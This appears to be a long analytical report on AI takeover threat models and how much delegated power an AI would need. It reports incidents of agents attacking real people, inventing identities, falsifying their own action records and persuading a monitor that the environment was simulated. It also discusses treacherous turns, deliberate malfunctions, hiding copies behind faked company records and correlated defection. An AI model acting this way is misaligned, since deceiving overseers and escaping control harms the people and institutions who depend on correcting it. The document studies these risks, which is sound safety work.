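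AISI has seen agents try this on real people. In late July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The most serious case was a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install. An agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

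The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, and AISI has found no real-world harm. According to AISI, the agent nearly succeeded in several cases, and the outcome depended more on an alert person than on any technical barrier. The agent had only a few days to work on strangers, so its failure is weak evidence of what a patient agent could do with a person who already trusted it. In simulations that AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

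AI does better in experiments on changing opinions, where Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. But people risk nothing by reading a message and shifting their view a little, whereas they could lose their job for letting a stranger into a building. An AI's success at changing opinions is therefore probably weak evidence that it could recruit accomplices.

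AI systems can also persuade other AI systems, which may be easier than persuading people. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run code on the company's systems because its task didn't cover them. Another agent ordered it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from one another. In a test, Anthropic found that one of its monitors, an AI that reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. As companies give more approval and checking work to AI, attackers will have more chances to use this kind of persuasion.

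### Earning money

Money can buy most of what the other channels provide, including computers, labour and stolen passwords. An AI could earn money by selling work or trading, or it could steal it, but banks check identities, payment companies look for fraud, and courts can freeze accounts. An escaped AI doing honest work could undercut the company that paid for its training, because it would not have to recover that cost. But it would need customers who didn't ask many questions, and at first its income would be tiny compared with that of a large AI company.

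The best evidence on this channel is an episode in the Mythos 5 run. The model needed an account to publish its software package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It found no free phone number, so it looked for money to buy one, trying credentials for online payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency. It got nothing, although it could get into a security company's database. It then found a free email provider that didn't ask for a phone number.

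This was one run, and the model had no need to keep trying once it found a free email provider. But the episode fits the idea of crucial capabilities, because skill at breaking into computers did not automatically bring in money. It also shows that a defence can fail because an attacker goes around it, since the payment controls worked and the package still went out.

For now, AI systems probably get far more money from people who delegate it to them than they acquire on their own. Stein's count of tool packages that can execute payments, for instance, grew more than thirtyfold in just over a year. The owners of delegated money can check where it goes, though they may stop checking.

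### Designing new tools and better AI

An AI might also make something that gives it power. It would need research ability and usually computing power or a laboratory, which its owners control. Experiments also take time, however clever their designer.

In software, an AI can sometimes develop a way to gain power within hours. Socket reports that in a separate assessment for OpenAI, Astra found previously unknown flaws in an operating system and, within 12 hours, built a working exploit that gave an ordinary user higher privileges on a hardened version. More worryingly, the agents in the Hugging Face incident developed a way to falsify the record of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. People who investigate an AI usually start from such records, so an agent that could alter them on a large scale would be much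 harder to catch.

Biology is slower and more dangerous. One defence is to keep dangerous capabilities out of the AI models that biologists use. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but might not survive fine-tuning (further training on new data). The same month, it published tests of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the originals protects less than it seems to. Making a weapon with such a model would still require materials and somewhere to work.

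Better AI is the most valuable thing an AI could design. An agent doing research inside an AI company might secretly use the company's computers for its own projects, or tamper with the training of the next model so that it shared the agent's goals. To guard against this, the company could track how its computers are used, review its training code and test each new model. Training can also go wrong without any agent planning it. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, agents increasingly probed their environments in ways OpenAI had not intended, and the training reinforced that behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do similar things later.

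Nobody has shown an AI secretly improving itself or its successor. If an AI could do this, it might need only a little delegated access to start, such as a researcher's account at an AI company. A more capable successor would be better at all four kinds of acquisition, whereas a stolen password opens one system until somebody changes it.

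## Why a superintelligence might need almost no delegated power

An AI that can acquire power for itself has less need of people to hand it over, and one with enough skill might need almost nothing from them. The best-known case for this is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and it comes down to four premises:

1. A superintelligence would outclass the rest of the world at the things a takeover depends on, such as strategy, hacking, persuasion and research.
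2. It could use those abilities to gain access, money and helpers without anyone noticing.
3. It could turn what it had gained into a decisive strategic advantage.
4. People could not respond in time to stop it.

If all four premises are true, R(c) is close to zero for a superintelligence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine the steps from AI to catastrophe and warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That is still high when the end of human control is at stake, and a superintelligence with several ways to complete a step would be less likely to get stuck there. But it is easy to find each premise plausible and become more confident in the conclusion than the four jointly justify.

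### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The last column below adds what the AI would still need from outside itself to use each one.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for | What it would still need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence amplification | making itself more intelligent | computers for experiments and training |
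| Strategizing | reaching distant goals against opposition | accurate information about the world |
| Social manipulation | escaping control, winning support, steering what people do | some way to reach people |
| Hacking | stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping control | a network connection |
| Technology research | weapons, surveillance, space transport | laboratories, materials and test results |
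| Economic productivity | earning money to spend on the takeover | customers, and an account in somebody's name |

An AI might not need all six to begin with. One that was very good at AI research, for example, could perhaps build its own social skills.

For Bostrom, an AI has a superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with a hacking superpower, for example, could beat all the world's hackers and security staff, along with whatever AI systems they use. A superintelligence only has to exceed the best individual humans, so it would not automatically have any of the six superpowers. It might gain them by running fast and in many copies, but that needs a further argument. If "superintelligence" means a system with all six, the first premise is true by definition, and the question becomes whether anyone could build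 such a system.

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers first build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and becomes vastly more intelligent, gaining any superpowers it lacked. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that they can't interfere.

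The AI doesn't run a company or an army in any of these phases. But once it does most of the work of improving itself, it is doing AI research on its developers' computers, presumably with their approval. That is delegated power, though it would hardly show up in a survey of AI adoption. Stix and colleagues also include AI research in their list of high-stakes contexts.

Much of the intuition that intelligence brings power comes from comparing humans with other animals. Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replies that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects the gap between a superintelligence and us to be like the gap between a man and a mouse, but Davis asks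 whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

When a reader compared AI to the Europeans who arrived in North America, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, replied that the Europeans weren't smarter than the people they met. They brought diseases, cannons and muskets, he said, and without modern tools they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch.

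Davis and Lee make a good case that more intelligence doesn't always mean more power. Their case is weaker against a superintelligence in the modern world, because the guns already exist. An unarmed settler who landed near a gun shop would have been in a much better position. So a lot depends on whether a superintelligence could get hold of what people have already built.

### What it would need at the start

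Even on Bostrom's argument, a superintelligence would need computing power, a channel to the outside world and some time.

Even a superintelligence would need some delegated power at the start, because someone would have to give it computers to run on. It would probably run at first only on its developer's machines, and it might be too large for most others. To copy itself elsewhere, it would have to find and gain control of enough suitable hardware.

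It would also need some way to affect the world. Sienicki and Sienicki write that cognitive ability does not automatically bring physical, economic, institutional or political power. An AI needs a software tool, a way to send messages, a place in some organisation's procedures, or people who act on what it writes, as Sotala's corporate adviser had.

A plan that involved ordering equipment or waiting for cells to grow would take weeks or months, and developers might switch off, retrain or replace the model in that time. Some copy of the AI would have to keep running or leave instructions for a later copy. Sienicki and Sienicki call this persistence. It doesn't require an instinct for self-preservation, because memory files and scheduled jobs can carry an activity on from one session to the next.

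In terms of the five parts of embedding, a superintelligence could start with a single function (research), the authority to give advice, no physical reach and one model, and its developer could depend on it so little that turning it off would be a small loss. Almost any AI product on sale today gives its model at least that much. A developer could go lower only by running the model rarely, cutting it off from networks and restricting who reads its output, and even those restrictions might not hold, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a system's initial limits are incomplete evidence about its later ones, since operators may give it a larger role and it may obtain more resources.

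### Gaining power unnoticed

A plan is easiest to hide before it starts. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a book excerpt, describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. In Bostrom's story, self-driving cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment and let it out after it behaves impeccably.

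He also describes how an AI might deliberately malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way, so that its engineers shut it down, believe they have learned something, and put more trust in the next system. If the next system had similar goals, the malfunction would have advanced them.

An AI that waits like this gives a security team nothing to detect, and its good behaviour will probably earn it more access. A superintelligence that could take over with almost no delegated power might end up with plenty of it anyway. But waiting is risky for the AI, because its developers might change its goals in training or a rival might take over first. Eventually it also has to move money, copy files or buy equipment, which people can notice.

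In his replies to readers on Understanding AI, Lee says he thinks an AI would struggle to build an army without being noticed, even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. Almost everywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. It would have to recruit skilled workers, who would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. If it chose a deserted Pacific island instead, it would first have to build ports and airports, which could take years, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops around the world might make a lot of small arms, but Lee thinks a global war needs heavier equipment and larger sites. He concedes that a superintelligence might think of something he can't.

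This seems right about a secret army but is less convincing about weapons that don't look like an army. A planning officer can recognise a tank factory, but a dangerous biology laboratory may look much like any other, and a drone company can operate openly with a human chief executive who believes in the product. If Lee is right, a superintelligence would have to rely on something compact and new, or on weapons that already exist.

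His readers suggested several ways an AI could get things done without a body. One pointed out that he could earn money at many remote jobs and use it to hire people in cities he would never visit. An AI could do the same, and there would be extreme economic pressure against any rule that stopped AI from spending money. An AI might also break into somebody's email and blackmail them.

Another reader gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where a computer directs staff to take goods off shelves and pack them. An AI that took over the computer could send any product anywhere without the workers realising. One that took over Google Maps could direct drivers into traffic jams. Lee asked how anyone would get from traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones to taking over the world. The reader replied that an AI might settle for influencing politics, for instance by making it harder for certain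 people to vote. That would be bad, but far short of a position from which humanity could not remove the AI. The readers were more convincing on how an AI could get people or machines to act for it than on how it could get enough of them to take over.

### The "whole civilisation" objection

One objection is that an AI would have to grow into something like a whole civilisation before it could threaten one, because conquerors usually have a country behind them, with farms, factories, soldiers and clerks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, answer this objection in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It.

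Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the intuition carries over from humans to AI, since one copy of an AI needn't be comparable to one person. But they think an AI could reach the numbers of a civilisation very quickly. Once computers can do something, they are soon doing it at an enormous scale. Recognising speech and drawing 3D graphics in real time required the most expensive machines for only a few years. It takes decades to raise and train a person, but a developer can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that around 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, shortly after its release. They therefore expect that once AI systems are smart enough to take over with a million copies, there will soon be a million copies.

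They expect an AI to gain physical capabilities by using human infrastructure. It could use existing computers, take control of industrial machines, have robots build better robot factories, and use DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed any of our infrastructure. Humans built a technological civilisation without any industry to start from, and a superintelligence would start with our industry already in place.

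The argument about numbers is strong, but most copies of a newly released model run on delegated computing power and are busy with other people's work. Those copies of GPT-5, for example, were running because OpenAI had the computers and customers wanted the product. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that such copies don't all work together today. A superintelligence would have to redirect them to its own goals or find computers elsewhere.

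How much a superintelligence could do with borrowed machines depends heavily on when it arrives. In 1950 it would have found no industrial robots to take over, no laboratories that made DNA to order, and no warehouses where software told the staff what to do. Most such machinery today follows fixed rules, so using it does not count as embedding AI. But an AI that broke into it would gain much the same power as if the owners had handed it over. So a superintelligence might need very little delegated power only because people have already delegated so much to ordinary machines.

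Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar reply to the objection that AI has no body. They argue that a robot body is only one way to affect the world, alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They also acknowledge that the studies they cite only show language models using tools such as calculators and search functions under test conditions, which doesn't establish that an AI could run critical infrastructure reliably. An AI that could break into a factory's control system might still be unable to keep the factory running.

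### Experiments and delay

To win a conflict with the rest of the world, an AI would probably need either a new technology or large amounts of an existing one. Developing or producing it would take time, and people disagree about how much of that time intelligence could save.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) identifies experimental verification as the bottleneck on progress, because ideas have to be tested in the world however quickly a system produces them. The paper derives a bound on how much intelligence alone can speed up progress and checks the bound in simulation.

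A simple calculation shows why there might be such a bound. Suppose thinking takes up a share *s* of a project's time, and the rest goes on building and testing. If an AI thinks *k* times faster but builds and tests no faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

which can never exceed 1/(1 − *s*). The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale. If two-thirds of that had been thinking (a figure chosen only for illustration), an infinitely fast thinker would still have needed five years.

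A superintelligence could partly get around this. It might choose better tests and so need fewer of them, run many at once, or replace some with simulations. It could also choose a technology that is quick to test. Software can take only hours, as with the exploit that GPT-6 Astra built in testing, whereas a fighter jet would be a poor choice for a secret takeover. The bound is therefore tight for some technologies and very loose for others, and an AI would presumably look for technologies where it is loose.

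*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that extra reasoning ability brings diminishing returns in real-world domains. In its view, AI has already absorbed most of what humans know, so further training on the same material adds little. It also argues that people gain new knowledge best by working together, helped by AI, robots and instruments such as satellites and microscopes, and that no AI could do this on its own. The paper accepts, however, that AI can make its underlying software more efficient.

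The need for experiments may limit a superintelligence less than it seems, for two reasons. An AI that has read everything may still have useful conclusions to draw from it, since scientists still make discoveries by connecting results published years apart. It could also pay a laboratory to run a test without explaining what the test was for. But each order costs money, takes time and leaves a record, so the need for experiments makes the takeover slower and easier to detect even if it doesn't prevent it.

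*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. If that is right, limits on the speed of research will not protect people for long. But much of that acceleration would presumably come from people openly using AI and giving it laboratories, funding and staff. An AI hiding from people would have far fewer of these resources. It could catch up if its developers provided them, but then its takeover would no longer be an example of one with almost no delegated power.

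### Whether people could respond in time

A treacherous turn gives no warning, and copying takes minutes, so an AI might do much of its preparation before any government could meet to discuss it. The physical parts of the plan would be slower. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes the risks an AI would face if it tried to build an ordinary robot economy. People could see the robot economy and attack it before it was finished. The AI would need a constant supply of electricity, which people can live without, and it would depend on a few data centres, which are vulnerable to air strikes, sabotage, kill switches and power cuts.

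According to the essay, this is why the best-known scenarios rely on nanotechnology, specifically microscopic machines that copy themselves. An AI could develop them in secret, perhaps needing a few weeks to order the DNA and a few days for the first machines to replicate. The machines could kill everyone at once, run without human help and replace the data centres. The timings are guesses, and nobody has built such machines. Many people think that superintelligence and nanotechnology are both unlikely, and the combination is less likely still. Defenders could also target each of the AI's advantages, according to the essay. For instance, if the plan requires somebody to synthesise DNA, governments could shut down the laboratories that do it.

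The essay then describes a takeover that needs neither. An AI of more modest ability takes power in one country through manipulation and human helpers, and rules through puppets. It builds robots that build more robots, largely underground. The essay's rough guess is that this might take about a year, with chip factories the main difficulty. The AI then attacks everyone else with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones. The essay acknowledges that the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of today's world economy and would be hard to hide. Other AI systems might also use that time to take over countries of their own.

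So without superintelligence, the AI needs to control a state and its industry before it can win, as we would expect from the trade-off between capability and embedding. The comparison also shows that the low-delegation case depends heavily on a compact technology that nobody could anticipate. Without that technology, a superintelligence would still be very dangerous, but people would have more warning signs and more time to act.

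### Taking control and surviving without people

The essay on robotic infrastructure also separates outcomes that discussions of AI takeover often treat as the same. An AI could kill everyone and destroy itself without any robots. It could also rule the world without robots by making people work for it. It would need robots that can run without people only if it wanted to rule a world with no people.

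Killing everyone would also be harder than taking over, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that extinction needs its own argument. People live all over the world, some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure, and some could adapt after institutions collapsed. An AI that wrecked every government would still need a way to reach the survivors. If it killed them too, and nobody was left to run the power stations, the AI would soon lose power and stop running.

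A takeover requires only that humanity cannot remove the AI. An AI that needed millions of human workers might still meet that condition, even though it would lose power if enough of them refused to work. Rulers have always depended on people who greatly outnumber them. A ruler can punish or replace one power station crew that walks out. Only a refusal by very many people at once would work, and an AI that could read most of their messages would be well placed to prevent one. An AI that depended on human workers would still be less secure than one with its own robots, because a few determined saboteurs in the right places could do it a lot of damage.

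How much power an AI needs beforehand therefore depends on the kind of takeover. An AI that kept people under its control might need a decisive weapon and good surveillance, while one that did without people would need mines, factories, power stations and chip plants that AI systems could run from end to end.

### The debate over self-sufficient AI

Lee and Ajeya Cotra of METR debated how far off that second condition is in the magazine Asterisk. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) had proposed self-sufficient AI as a new milestone to replace arguments about whether "artificial general intelligence" has arrived, and judged it plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss it as AI systems integrated with factories, mines, chip plants and robots, so that they need no human labour, mental or physical, to keep growing their own population.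 If a plague killed everybody, these systems would keep the power plants running, repair what broke, and eventually mine quartz and turn it into more chips. Cotra regards this as a requirement for AI systems to drive humanity extinct in pursuit of their own goals. She also thinks it would come pretty late, and that weaker versions will probably matter more for policy.

She thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

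Lee's main reason is that things in the physical world take longer than people expect. Six years earlier he had gone to see Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are not everywhere, and he suspects that repairs, maintenance staff and thin profit margins held them back. His other example is Waymo, whose self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago. It proved very hard to predict how long the remaining cases would take.

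Cotra and Lee disagree about what is wrong with humanoid robots. Cotra says that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, and that they aren't very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is poor. Better AI would therefore make the existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are poor as well. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just the right force, while a robot that can dance may still crush what it picks up. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

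Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate a yearly doubling in production once everyone agreed that the robot bodies were good enough. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots this year and doubled output every year, they would have made about 10 million in total by the end of the tenth year and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. That is within Lee's range, so the dispute is mostly about when the doubling starts. Lee also objects that production figures mean little if the robots don't last. If each one worked for a week and nobody could repair it, factories making 100 million a year would keep only about two million in service.

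Several of Lee's obstacles, such as thin margins and regulatory approval, are commercial or legal. They matter in a forecast about a world that people still run, but an AI that had already taken control would not need profits or permits. It would still have to build the factories and make robots that last.

They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know how particular machines behave. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on that knowledge, since automating chip production would be profitable, and that AI will also get better at working things out from textbooks and by trial and error. Clara Collier, their interviewer, pointed out that companies have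 less incentive to automate the many small industries that supply the chip makers. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover most of those.

The disagreement between them that matters most for takeover is over how many people an AI population would need before it became self-sufficient. Cotra asked about a case in which a thousand unskilled workers wore head cameras and took instructions from AI through earpieces. Lee thinks a society like that would be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, if people accepted it, but that it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra explained that she had in mind millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing what the robots couldn't. Lee still thought that was too few people, because someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings and clear the fault at a particular mine in Chile, and even if robots do 99% of each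 job, people have to be there to do the remaining 1%.

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She wants researchers to map the whole chain and track how that number shrinks. Whether it falls to a million, 100,000 or 1,000 matters because an AI that needed only a few thousand people could perhaps coerce them or find willing defectors. An AI that needed tens of millions would have to govern something more like a country.

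Cotra sees a second route to self-sufficiency that mostly bypasses robots. Superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and machines in laboratory research that produces something small, partly biological and able to copy itself. This is close to the nanotechnology in the scenarios above, and it would need far less physical embedding than a robot economy. She finds it hard to be confident that this route is very unlikely. Lee doesn't rule it out either, but he thinks it might take decades. He notes that engineers can build an aeroplane that outdoes a bird in some respects, but are nowhere near building one that can land on a branch as efficiently. Cotra traces the disagreement to how quickly systems much more intelligent than the best humans could discover radically new technology, so the same doubts about experiments and delay apply here.

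A superintelligence might be able to take over first and build its own mines and robots afterwards. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom thinks that a single patient and careful agent with no opponents could eventually take over much of the accessible universe, even if it were only as intelligent as a human. If so, the hard part is getting rid of the opposition. If Lee's median is right, building the mines and robots might take fifty years, and for much of that time the AI would need to keep tens of millions of people alive and at work.

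## Why human-level AI would need to be deeply embedded

A superintelligence might take over using stolen computers and a weapon nobody had anticipated. AI systems about as capable as people could not count on inventing such a weapon in secret. They would have to outnumber people or already be running what people would need to fight back. Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes begins with how AI systems could outnumber people.

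### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 a developer builds a single, roughly human-level AI system. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so once training ends, the developer can use the same machines to run many copies.

He took his figures from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, partly by comparing it with the human brain. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second:

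10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power that trained the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. If the training took only three months, the same machines could run more than a billion copies at once. Even 300 million copies is over 1,000 times as many workers as Intel or Google employs, over 100 times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These comparisons count each copy as one worker, but a copy that runs all year works 8,760 hours and a full-time employee about 2,000, so the copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion employees.

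The number of copies could then grow, because copies doing skilled work could earn money to buy more computers, and some could research how to run more copies on the same computers. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly lead to a population of billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. He concludes that anything with human-like skills, a population in the same range as ours and the aim of disempowering us would threaten all of civilisation.

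Karnofsky chose these inputs in 2022, and the result is very sensitive to them. He assumes a copy needs about a tenth as much compute to run as the central estimate in Cotra's report. With the central estimate, the compute from the same training run could run about 30 million copies. But he notes that the report's central assumptions together would give more copies than his, though human-level AI would arrive later.

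Estimates from 2025 and 2026 start from existing computers, and most of them point to millions of copies. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, October 2025), published by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used far more tokens than a person would on software tasks of known length, which lowers the total to between 2.4 and 24 million. The paper's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it covers only tasks that AI could already do. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post and a much weaker source, estimates about 6.8 million for the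 whole world. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

Seven million workers is less than 1% of the world workforce, but far more than the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts at the leading AI companies. The number may also rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. If that growth continued and each worker needed the same amount of computing power, seven million would become more than 100 million within two years.

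### Why numbers would not be enough

Karnofsky responds to the objection that AIs have no bodies by comparing them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that we would be right to worry about those people, so we should also worry about a huge population of AIs. But we couldn't reach people on another planet, whereas the AIs would run on servers in particular buildings, and somebody could cut the power.

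He accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs. They would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property they control where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build weapons. He describes several ways to get one, and nearly all are easier for AIs that people already rely on.

AIs could recruit human allies by deceiving them, threatening them, or honestly promising to treat them better after a takeover. The allies would rent servers and buy land with money the AIs had shown them how to make. Because people would own the property on paper, the authorities might have no reason to look at it. An AI that has never dealt with anyone would have to recruit strangers, which agents tried and failed to do during AISI's hacking exercise. After handling a minister's email for five years, however, an AI would know whom the minister trusts and what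 would embarrass him.

AIs could also hide at the company that runs them. They might find security holes in its servers and fake the records, so that managers saw a million copies working on the company's products while the copies worked for themselves. This would only work at a company that already runs a million copies, and it would work best if the company has let AIs do most of the checking.

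If AIs already operated many drones and other weapons, they could defend territory themselves or offer a government their help in return for protection. Even without such a deal, a government that feared a rival's AI programme would have good reason to build research sites with their own power supply, protection from missiles and very few visitors. AIs that did most of the work at such a site would have a headquarters guarded by an army.

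From there, the AIs could earn money, buy more computers and build up enough weapons that people would hesitate to attack them, as people now hesitate to attack many small countries. Karnofsky adds that a very large population of AIs could fit in a small space, perhaps underground, or be spread over several sites. They could also work with people, some of them unwitting, to manufacture robots with hidden back doors. When the headquarters attacked, AIs in ordinary jobs elsewhere could join in. People could shut down any AIs they caught helping, but they would then struggle to make much use of their own servers and robots, while the headquarters could still use all of its own.

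Embedding also makes it riskier to act on a suspicion that AIs are attempting a takeover. If AIs did a fiftieth of a country's work, the government could switch them all off as a precaution and face a month or so of disruption. If they also routed its freight and maintained the software in its power stations, switching them off over a false alarm could leave cities without food. The government would want to be very sure first, and the AIs could use that delay to advance the takeover.

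### Christiano's correlated failure

Karnofsky's AIs have to build a headquarters, but AIs that were embedded deeply enough might not need one. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023) describes a world in which AI systems design and run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most of the code, make most trades and run most investment firms. They would also do the fighting in any war. When people act in these areas, they rely on AIs to tell them what is happening and what to do about it.

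People would understand such a world less and less. An AI that has seen far more data about its field than any person, and thinks faster, will make decisions that nobody can easily follow. Today a company that wants to use AI usually has to understand it fairly well, because people fit the AI to the job. Once AIs do that too, nobody at the company has to understand either the AI or the job. Christiano points out that most people already don't know how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that somebody does, but eventually no person would know.

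People who can't judge an AI's reasoning can still judge its results, so they would increasingly follow its recommendations, see what happened, and train it on the outcome. That teaches an AI to produce results that look good to the people measuring them, which is not quite the same as producing good results. People would also find it harder to spot a problem or step in, so other AIs would do most of the monitoring. AIs would do most of the policing and defence too, because decisions there have to be quick and one side often deliberately complicates a conflict.

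Christiano doesn't think this is necessarily bad. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could eventually overpower humanity, but people let systems gain that ability only once they are confident that the systems wouldn't try. Christiano said in 2023 that if every system trained with deep learning had turned against people at once, we would probably have been OK. Equally hostile systems could be fatal in the world he describes, because they would be so deeply embedded.

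One member of Christiano's audience objected that society already depends on machines, such as the power grid, whose simultaneous failure would be a disaster. Another mentioned PID controllers, the devices that hold temperatures and pressures steady in many kinds of equipment. Christiano agreed that this was plausible and didn't find it striking. But a broken controller does nothing afterwards, so the survivors could rebuild. After a correlated defection, the AI systems that caused the collapse would still be running and could stop anyone from rebuilding.

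In 2019 Christiano described how such a world might end. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, AIs that want influence behave well while they are too weak to win a fight for it. Now and then one misjudges its chances. For example, an automated company runs off with the money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists being switched off. People deal with each case and keep using AI, because giving it up would be expensive and nobody can say how large the overall danger is. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would scare them into doing more.

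In Christiano's account, society could eventually become unable to recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Systems that had behaved well in order to gain influence might then gain more by turning on people. He expects this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems go wrong and worsen the crisis. This puts other systems in situations unlike anything in their training, and they go wrong too, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. It could also happen without any visible catastrophe. Military leaders might give an order, find that the machines ignore it, and then find that their response depends on the same machines.

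AIs might be able to take over without plotting together. Christiano compares the situation to a revolt or a coup, which has two stable outcomes. Each AI behaves if it expects the others to stop it, and joins in if it expects them to join in. Suppose a takeover succeeds if at least a share *k* of the AIs defect. An AI that wants power should then defect only if it expects at least that share to defect. In a lightly automated world, *k* is above 1, so even all the AIs together would lose, and the only stable outcome is that they all behave. For perfectly coordinated AIs, the required delegation is the amount of embedding at which *k* falls to 1. As *k* drops further, fewer early defectors are needed to make the others expect success. Christiano thinks the situation becomes very unstable if AIs could easily overpower people, because a war or a few strange failures might lead them to defect.

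One weakness in this account is that the AIs with the most influence also have the most to lose in a collapse, so they might do better by policing the others. China's warlord era gives some support to both views. After central authority broke down in 1916, military commanders across the country became warlords without a common plan, but they then spent years fighting one another. If AIs defected like that, people might have several hostile powers to bargain with, which would be terrible but fall short of a takeover.

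Christiano also doesn't specify which functions the AIs would have to run before recovery became impossible. They might need to run armies, or running power and food supplies might be enough. Until someone settles that, his account gives a convincing reason to think that a point of no return exists, but little help in recognising it.

### Whether human-level systems could manage it

Even a developer that could run hundreds of millions of copies might not be able to use them. A trading company that received a million capable new employees tomorrow would have to decide what each of them did and in what order, and stop them from contradicting one another in front of customers. Much of what they produced would be designs, which would face the same delays in building and testing as a superintelligence's would. Some work, perhaps including scientific research, is easier to divide up, and more capable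 AIs could manage the rest. If human-level AI arrived gradually, companies would also have time to reorganise around it.

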